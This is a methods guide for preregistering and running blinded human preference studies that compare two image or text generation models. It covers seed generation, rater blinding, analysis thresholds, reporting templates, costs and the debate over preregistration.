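Before generating images for the main study, the team preregisters it by posting a time-stamped plan on a public website. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) reproduces a short form from one such site, AsPredicted, that covers the main question, the outcome measure, the conditions, the analysis, the rules for excluding data and the sample size. Fixing the sample size prevents researchers from stopping vote collection as soon as their preferred model is ahead.

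The team adds its rules for seeds, sampling settings and failed images to the plan. It can still change the plan if something unexpected happens, as long as the final paper describes and explains each change.

### Drawing seeds and generating images

The study needs 4,320 seeds, one for each image. The registered plan gives only the rule for producing them. After the next national lottery draw, a program combines the winning numbers with the prompt number, the pair number and the model's name. It passes the result through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any text into a number that looks random, and uses the first 32 bits as the seed. The team publishes the full list before generating any images.

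Anyone can check the list by repeating this calculation. Wang and colleagues instead took their training seeds from a computer's secure random number generator, so readers have to trust that the researchers drew them only once.

Each prompt has its own seeds, and the two models do not share them, because the app's users will receive independently generated images.

The team runs both models on the same type of GPU, with the same software and number format, and generates one image at a time. If the computer crashes, the team repeats the run with the same seed, but it keeps any blank image that a model produces.

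The archive contains all 4,320 images exactly as raters will see them, along with the prompts, seeds, settings and software versions. The team could use it later to compare the best of three images from each model.

### Showing the images to raters

Raters should not be able to tell which model made an image. The team gives the files random names and removes any embedded information about the model. For each pair, the program randomly chooses which model's image goes on the left. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (Elangovan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) recommends this shuffling because people can rely too heavily on the first thing they see. The team checks the program's records to make sure the shuffling worked.

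Each rater judges ten pairs of images, each from a different prompt. For each pair, the rater sees the prompt and chooses the left image, the right image or "no preference". Elangovan and colleagues point out that without the "no preference" option, people who have no strong opinion may report a slight preference, and may answer differently if asked again minutes later.

Each rater also sees two attention checks, in which one of the images belongs to an unrelated prompt. A program disqualifies anyone who chooses the wrong image in either check, without using their real votes, and a new rater judges the same ten pairs.

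### Fixing the rules for the analysis

The plan contains these rules:

- A vote for the aligned model counts as +1, a vote for the baseline as −1 and "no preference" as 0.
- A blank image loses to a normal one, and two blank images tie.
- Data collection stops at 2,160 valid judgements, and nobody calculates the result before then.
- The standard error allows for links between votes on the same prompt and votes by the same person.
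- The team will conclude that people prefer the aligned model if the whole 95% interval is above zero, and that the advantage is large enough to matter only if the whole interval is above 7 points.
- It will conclude that there is no difference that matters if the whole 90% interval lies between −7 and +7 points.

Every prompt receives three judgements, so averaging by prompt or by judgement gives the same result. The team may also look for patterns in portraits, landscapes or other kinds of images, but it will label those findings exploratory.

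### Reporting the result

The results paragraph might read:

Raters preferred the aligned model's image in 870 of 2,160 judgements (40.3%), preferred the baseline's in 670 (31.0%) and had no preference in 620 (28.7%). The net preference was +9.3 percentage points (95% interval: 4.7 to 13.8). The interval accounts for variation in prompts from the same app, images from both models and raters from the same population, but not for variation between training runs. The study used 720 prompts, three images per model and prompt, and 216 raters who judged ten pairs each. The researchers gave every image a different seed and published all the seeds before generating the images. They discarded no images and counted the blank ones, two from the aligned model and three from the baseline, as losses. They replaced eleven raters who failed an attention check.

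The team can conclude that people prefer the aligned model's images, but not that the advantage is large enough to matter, because the interval includes values below the 7-point threshold. The estimate of 9.3 points is above the threshold, so the team might still reasonably release the model.

The paragraph gives all three counts, not just the 56.5% win rate without ties. It also states what the interval covers. Wang and colleagues did the same for one of their intervals, writing that it "covers prompt sampling only, not training noise".

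### What existing reporting templates include

Several templates help researchers report human evaluations, but they omit most details of how the outputs were generated. Otani and colleagues provide a table and a fill-in paragraph for image studies. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) presents the latest version of the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a much longer form designed for language technology. Image studies can use it too, since its list of output types includes images. Elangovan and colleagues provide a checklist for evaluations of language models.

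| Detail | Otani and colleagues | Belz and Thomson | Elangovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of outputs or test cases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of raters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How researchers selected the outputs | No | Yes | No |
| Statistical power | No | Yes | No |
| Preregistration | No | Yes | No |
| Seeds and sampling settings | No | No | No |
| Samples generated per prompt | No | No | No |
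| Discarded or regenerated outputs | No | No | No |

Even the datasheet's question about selection can fail to reveal cherry-picking. One of its options is a simple random selection from a larger set of outputs. Suppose researchers generate ten images per prompt, keep the best, and then choose 100 of those at random for the study. They could tick the random selection option without mentioning the earlier selection.

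The team in the example completes the datasheet and adds the missing details:

- how it drew the seeds, and whether the models shared them
- the sampling settings, hardware, number format and batch size
- the number of outputs it generated for each prompt, and the number it showed to raters
- every output that it discarded or regenerated, with the reason
- the number of training runs behind each model

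Belz and Thomson recommend completing the datasheet before the experiment, as part of preregistration. Researchers can update it afterwards if, for example, the number of raters had to change.

### Adapting the protocol to text

A comparison of two language models can follow the same steps, with a few changes. The team generates answers at the temperature users will have and saves each answer in full, along with any hidden instructions. If those instructions include the date, the team uses the same date throughout. Both models have the same length limit, and raters see answers that reach it unedited. When two answers are identical, the team records a tie without showing them to anyone.

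Judging text usually takes longer than judging images. If comparing two answers takes two and a half minutes, 15 hours of raters' time provides only 360 judgements. If 36 raters share 360 prompts, with one judgement per prompt, and the variance components are the same as in the image pilot, the standard error would be 5.2 points. The study would then have 80% power to detect a true difference of about 14.5 points. A text study would need its own pilot because its variance components could be quite different.

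Preferences are also a poor measure of accuracy. Elangovan and colleagues warn that people tend to find fluent text more truthful, and fine-tuning may well make answers more fluent. To find out whether the aligned model is more accurate, raters should check individual factual claims instead of giving an overall verdict.

### A cheaper version

A small team could skip the pilot and use 200 prompts, with one image per model and one judgement per pair. If 40 people judge five pairs each, and the variance components are the same as in the larger study, the standard error is 6.4 points, so the study would have 80% power only for true differences of about 18 points or more.

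This version can show a large preference for typical single images, but it can no longer support several other claims:

- It can't show that two models are about equally good. The 90% interval would extend 10.5 points either side of the estimate, so it could never fit between −7 and +7 points.
- It can't separate variation between prompts from variation between samples or raters.
- It says nothing about the variety of a model's images or the best of several tries.
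- It has too few judgements for reliable conclusions about particular kinds of prompts.

Relying on a few colleagues as judges would weaken the comparison further. If five people judged 40 pairs each, the standard error would rise to 9.7 points, and the team should limit its conclusion to those five people. The judges should not include anyone who saw the models' outputs during development and might recognise their styles.

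The small team can keep the other safeguards, which take very little effort. It can write a one-page plan, draw the seeds in advance, show every image it generates, hide the models' names and save the files.

### Do several samples cost too much?

In the image example, generating extra samples takes less time than collecting the judgements. Yang and colleagues measured Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at 10.8 seconds per image on one A800 GPU, using 40 steps and a resolution of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. At that speed, one GPU would generate all 4,320 images in about 13 hours. The 2,160 judgements would take 15 hours of people's time at 25 seconds each, the pace of the slower raters in the screening test by Otani and colleagues.

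Researchers already generate this many images for automatic tests. For one benchmark, Yang and colleagues made 3,318 for every method and setting they compared.

Drawing more samples doesn't have to require more judgements. The design in the example collects three judgements per prompt, one for each of three image pairs. With one pair per prompt, the team would need nearly seven raters per pair, or about 4,800 judgements in total, to reach the same precision.

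The objection is stronger when each output is expensive, and the earlier cost formulas then favour fewer outputs with more raters for each.

### Does preregistration slow research?

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the arguments as a dialogue between two fictional philosophers. The sceptic argues that experiments in language technology already give quick feedback, and that reviewing plans would take up researchers' time. The sceptic adds that forms tend to grow longer, and that the burden would fall mainly on honest researchers, because dishonest ones could explore the data first and then register only what worked.

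Søgaard and colleagues assume that reviewers assess each plan before the study begins, and this review would account for much of the delay. But the team in the example only needs to upload a time-stamped document. Van Miltenburg and colleagues report that preregistration adds little work in their experience, and suggest that researchers could register only the human evaluation. They also note that researchers can keep a plan private until the study is finished, so competitors need not see it before then.

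The full datasheet takes more effort. Shimorina and Belz (2022) called the effort of completing an earlier version "substantial", though Belz and Thomson say the effort decreases considerably with each use. A team in a hurry could register the short plan first and complete the rest while the raters work.

The problem of exploring data before planning the analysis is most serious when researchers reuse existing data, because they have no clear deadline for making a plan. In a human preference study, the deadline is just before the first rater votes. Preregistration still can't prevent fraud, as van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge, since researchers could register several plans or run the study before registering. Taking the seeds from a lottery drawn after registration makes it harder to run the study first. If the model is open, other researchers could regenerate some of the images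 from those seeds and check that they broadly match the originals.

The sceptic also worries that preregistration would discourage exploratory research. The other philosopher replies that exploratory work would not need a plan, and that researchers can revise a plan during a project. In the example, the team could try different training methods and look at as many images as it liked before the final comparison.

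Wang and colleagues show that planning an evaluation in advance need not take long or rule out new ideas. They fixed their test prompts, scoring code and main comparisons on 13 November 2026 and completed the paper the same month. Two days after fixing the plan, they added another set of training prompts, and they decided what result would count as success before training a model on those prompts.
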